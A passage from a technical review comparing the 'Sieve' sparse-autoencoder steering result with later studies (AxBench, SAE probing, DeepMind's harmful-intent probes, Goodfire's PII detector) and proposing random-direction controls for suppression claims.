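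Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind later cited the result but did not replicate it. They considered it a somewhat niche case that depends on a fairly simple concept.

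## How the result stands beside other tests of sparse autoencoders

Sieve came out in December 2024. By the end of March 2025, three larger studies had compared SAEs with simpler methods, and the SAEs did worse in all three.

### The negative results of 2025

*AxBench* is the closest of the three to Sieve, because it also steered Gemma 2 models. It covered 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each. Every method had to make the 2B and 9B models work a given concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency (F), for following the instruction (I) and for including the concept (C). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

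score = 3 / (1/F + 1/I + 1/C)

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a method gains nothing by forcing the concept into gibberish.

| Method | Average steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

The difference-in-means vector is calculated the same way as CAA, but it beat the SAE methods here, while CAA lost to them in Sieve. The vector and the SAE methods both scored so far below prompting here that which of them scored higher would matter little to someone choosing a method.

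The second study tested detection instead of steering. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The SAE probes used only the features whose activations differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly on the model's activations.

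To compare SAE probes fairly with other methods, the team imagined a practitioner who tries every method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then checks its test score. The SAE is useful if adding it to the options raises that score. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked the SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it slightly lowered the average test score. The team then reduced the training set to as few as two examples, and separately made one class as rare as 5%. SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. Logistic regression outperformed an SAE probe in two direct comparisons, one with up to half of the training labels flipped and one on eight tasks with altered test data.

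In some of the harder settings, the practitioner would have chosen the SAE probe on up to 40 tasks. Anyone who studied just one of those tasks could have reported a success for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues call Sieve promising but note that it covers only a single example, which isn't enough to rule out this kind of luck.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task where they thought SAEs might have an advantage. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user's request was harmful, then tested them on different datasets and on jailbreaks that were not in the training data. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, for example by asking the model only to put a dangerous text into capitals. They expected a probe built from a few clear concepts to work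 better under such changes than one that could use any pattern in the activations.

Instead, an ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new data. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training set. A probe with about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar requests, but did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it received the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x, so some of the information about harmful intent seems to have been in the SAE's reconstruction error. That loss would hurt Sieve less, because conditional clamping adds the error back and uses the SAE only to decide where and how to edit.

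The SAEs did help the team notice a flaw in its data, where one class differed from the other in details such as ending in brackets. Even so, the team shifted effort away from fundamental SAE research for the time being, citing its own negative result and the others.

### DeepMind's comment on Sieve and Marks's reply

Smith and colleagues called Sieve a niche case when explaining the exceptions to this pattern. They wrote that the few successes with clear baselines came mostly from "somewhat niche or contrived settings", and they gave "is a regex" as an example of a concept that is probably easy for an SAE to capture.

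One reader of the DeepMind post argued that an SAE might learn the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the benchmark's. A probe trained on the benchmark's labels would then have an unfair advantage. Regexes leave less room for such a difference, because a regex has an exact definition, whereas harmful intent depends on where the labeler draws the line.

Marks objected to testing SAEs by only restricting a probe to a small number of features. On this view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable features, with nothing missing. Marks accepted probing as a fair test when people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones the probe may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about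 detecting harmful intent, so a method that fails at it loses some of its practical justification. Slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

Marks preferred to look for the value of interpretability where good labels are hard to collect. For example, a model that repeats what people already believe and a model that gives its own conclusions may answer identically on every example researchers can label. Another participant doubted that such cases would come up much in practice if researchers put as much effort into data as into interpretability. Marks's own best example was work with colleagues that used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when guessing people's professions, without any labels for gender. That example became weaker when someone later found that deleting gendered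 words also worked well.

Marks had already doubted that regexes were such a case. A later post, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, argued more generally that standard machine-learning techniques are better suited to problems that people can readily detect in a model's behaviour. Marks and the DeepMind team disagreed about what the probing experiments showed, but both had reasons to think that SAEs would matter more on tasks other than Sieve's.

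### What later work changed

The AxBench result depended heavily on which features the researchers used. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features with data instead of a language model's descriptions. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that fired often on posts with a given tag and seldom on others. They dropped features with little effect on the model's output and tags with too few posts, then kept the 50 best matches. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one setting for all features.

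Steering Gemma 2 9B with features chosen this way came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums but still fell short of prompting. A random sample of features with their usual labels did about as badly as in AxBench. Part of the gain may come from easier concepts, since prompting also did better with the new labels. Keeping the best 50 matches also favours topics that the SAE represents well, whereas a company with one particular problem can't choose its topic.

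The result removes much of the apparent conflict between Sieve and AxBench. The Sieve team looked for features that fit one concept and tried a range of strengths, so an average over hundreds of automatically labelled features is a poor guide to how well theirs should have worked. But a clearly labelled feature may still steer poorly. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs and found only a weak link between how interpretable an SAE's features were and how well they steered. Choosing features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token improved steering scores by about 53% over the best earlier selection method.

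Two papers from early 2026 raised other doubts. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated Anthropic's steering experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. The basic method worked. Steering with a coffee feature in layer 18 changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. But results varied with the layer, the steering strength and the context. Edits to early layers tended to produce chaotic output, and edits to late layers had little effect. Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", also fired on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead.

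These are selected examples, and Ronge and colleagues don't claim that they are representative. The examples still suggest checking whether a feature labeled "regex" in Sieve responds to backslashes and brackets in general, because suppressing it could then damage file paths or string formatting. Benchify's task is narrow, which makes such a fault easier to find and less harmful than it would be in a general chatbot.

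Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, examined whether standard tests could distinguish a trained SAE from one that had learned much less. They fixed parts of the SAE at random values, or let its decoder directions move only a limited distance from a random start. The best of these restricted SAEs nearly matched the fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts in the model.

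The most successful version was only partly random, because its decoder directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees. When the directions were fixed, editing scores fell to around 0.6. The size of the dictionary is more relevant to Sieve. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance, so finding one that detects regexes is weak evidence that the SAE has discovered how the model represents them. But Sieve's practical claim requires only a feature that works.

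In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, three common SAE designs recovered 7–9% of the features, while TopK, the design that the Sieve team trained for Llama, recovered 43%. All four designs found mainly the most frequent features, which somewhat supports the team's decision to train on code, where regexes are far more common than in ordinary text.

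The best-known success since Sieve is also about detection. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system Goodfire built to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. It is the vendor's own account, written with Rakuten staff. For privacy reasons, the team had to train on synthetic messages. SAE probes kept their accuracy on real messages much better than probes on raw activations did, and Rakuten deployed the SAE version.

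But a smaller finetuned model found complete items of personal data as often as the SAE probe, and did better when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues that the SAE probe is cheaper to extend to new categories. The company cites Sieve as an earlier case in which SAEs beat probes, and offers several guesses about why its own result differs from most others. One is that its probes classify single tokens, whereas Kantamneni's and Smith's teams classified whole prompts. Sieve's detector also works on single tokens and, like Rakuten's, looks for patterns with a recognisable written form. Two cases are too few to show that either similarity explains the results.

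### Which differences between the tasks matter

These studies differ from Sieve in several ways, any of which might explain why SAEs did well in some tests and badly in others.

| Study | Task | Concept | Labelled data | Tokens edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sieve | Suppress | Regexes | Scarce, but a program could make more | All, or only where the feature fires |
| *AxBench* | Induce | 500 varied concepts | 144 examples per concept | All |
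| Jørgensen and Hansen | Induce | Forum topics | At least 50 posts per topic | All |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Detect | 113 varied tasks | 2 to 1,024 examples | None |
| Smith and colleagues | Detect | Harmful intent | 4,046 examples | None |
| Goodfire | Detect | Personal data | Synthetic messages only | None |

Researchers have most directly tested label scarcity, the first explanation Marks gave for Sieve's result. On the 113 tasks, SAEs gained nothing on average even with a handful of examples, which is evidence against label scarcity as a general explanation. But those probes only had to detect a concept. A direction learned from a few examples could be good enough for detection and still have bad side effects when used for steering.

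DeepMind's explanation, that the concept is simple, remains a conjecture. One of the 113 tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", which is at least as simple as a regex, yet the SAE probe performed poorly when the researchers changed the language of the sentences. The probe used eight features, the least relevant of which concerned scientific equipment. Keeping only the feature for living rooms improved the result slightly. A simple concept may therefore help only if someone picks the right feature by hand, as the Sieve team did.

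The evidence on suppression is thinner. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a method's success at inducing a behaviour may not carry over to suppressing it, so each needs its own test. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) used AxBench's scale to measure steering towards six levels of thinking, from remembering facts to creating something new. Its sparse-feature method beat CAA on most levels. But every method scored below 0.51 out of 2 on the "remember" level, where the model had to stop its habitual elaboration, so the result gives no reason to expect SAEs in particular to suppress habits well.

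*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested steering in both directions with interventions trained for the purpose. Prompting was usually stronger, but the trained interventions kept suppressing a concept under jailbreaks that defeated a prompt. That advantage would matter little to Benchify, whose models ignored the ban without a jailbreak. Kantamneni and colleagues note that Farrell's team found clamping SAE features less effective than existing methods for removing knowledge about bioweapons. The clamping edited only where the features fired, so SAEs can do worse than other methods even when the task is suppression and the edits are conditional.

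There is better evidence that the timing of edits matters, but it doesn't favour SAEs in particular. Eshraghi and colleagues varied the timing while keeping the direction fixed, and found that timing mattered. They took their direction from SAE features because they expected it to interfere less with unrelated behaviour, but this comparison didn't test that. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) proves a narrower point about when to clamp. Suppose every harmful prompt scores above 0.1 on some detector, while some harmless ones score between 0 and 0.1. Clamping only above 0.1 then catches the same harmful prompts as clamping above 0, and leaves more harmless ones alone. The proof works for any detector that separates the prompts this way, including a linear probe. Jørgensen and Hansen got good results while editing every token, so selective timing isn't always necessary for inducing a concept.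 None of these studies gave a CAA vector and an SAE feature the same timing on a task like Benchify's.

### The controls that a claim like Sieve's now needs

A November 2026 paper on a similar problem shows how easily a suppression result can mislead. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, finetuned three models on synthetic medical notes that contained names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. They then used SAE features to make the models less likely to reveal these details. At each token where the chosen feature was active, they applied

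x′ = x − 2zd

where z is the feature's activation and d its decoder direction. This reverses the feature's contribution, from +zd to −zd. With three models, three layers in each and four kinds of personal data, they had 36 cases.

By the usual measure, a drop in the probability of the correct personal detail, the method seemed to work in 17 of them. The researchers then repeated the edits at the same tokens and with the same size, but in a random direction r of length 1:

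x′ = x − 2‖zd‖r

If an edit along a random direction works as well as the original edit, the feature's direction has no special effect. The chosen feature therefore had to have at least five times the effect of the random direction. The correct detail also had to move down the model's ranking of possible next tokens, because a detail can become less probable and still be the model's first choice. Only one of the 36 cases passed every test.

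In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, random directions suppressed names more than the chosen feature did, as did all 20 of the other features the team drew from the same SAE. In Llama, the chosen feature beat random directions, but 14 of 20 other features beat it, a failure that the comparison with random directions had missed. Features from the same SAE make a harder comparison because they resemble the patterns that occur in the model.

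The side effects followed the same pattern. In the case that passed, accuracy on two medical tests and MMLU changed by at most one point. In two that failed, it dropped by 12 to 34 points. Lee and colleagues checked only three cases this way, and their models had learned the synthetic data through finetuning. Their failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how likely Sieve is to fail, but their controls still apply to it. *REINS* (2026), a study of steering models to refuse harmful requests, already includes a random-feature baseline.

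For Sieve, the first control would keep the regex detector but replace the decoder direction with a random one of equal size. The second, like the test Farrell's team ran on its own method, would use the directions of other features from the same SAE, preferably ones that also fire on code. If either control reduced regexes as much as the regex direction does, at the same code quality, the regex direction would be unnecessary. A third run would apply the CAA vector at the same times as the SAE feature. Each run would also need to count the generated tests that pass on correct code. Sieve needed eight GPU-hours per method, so the three extra runs would take about a day on one GPU.
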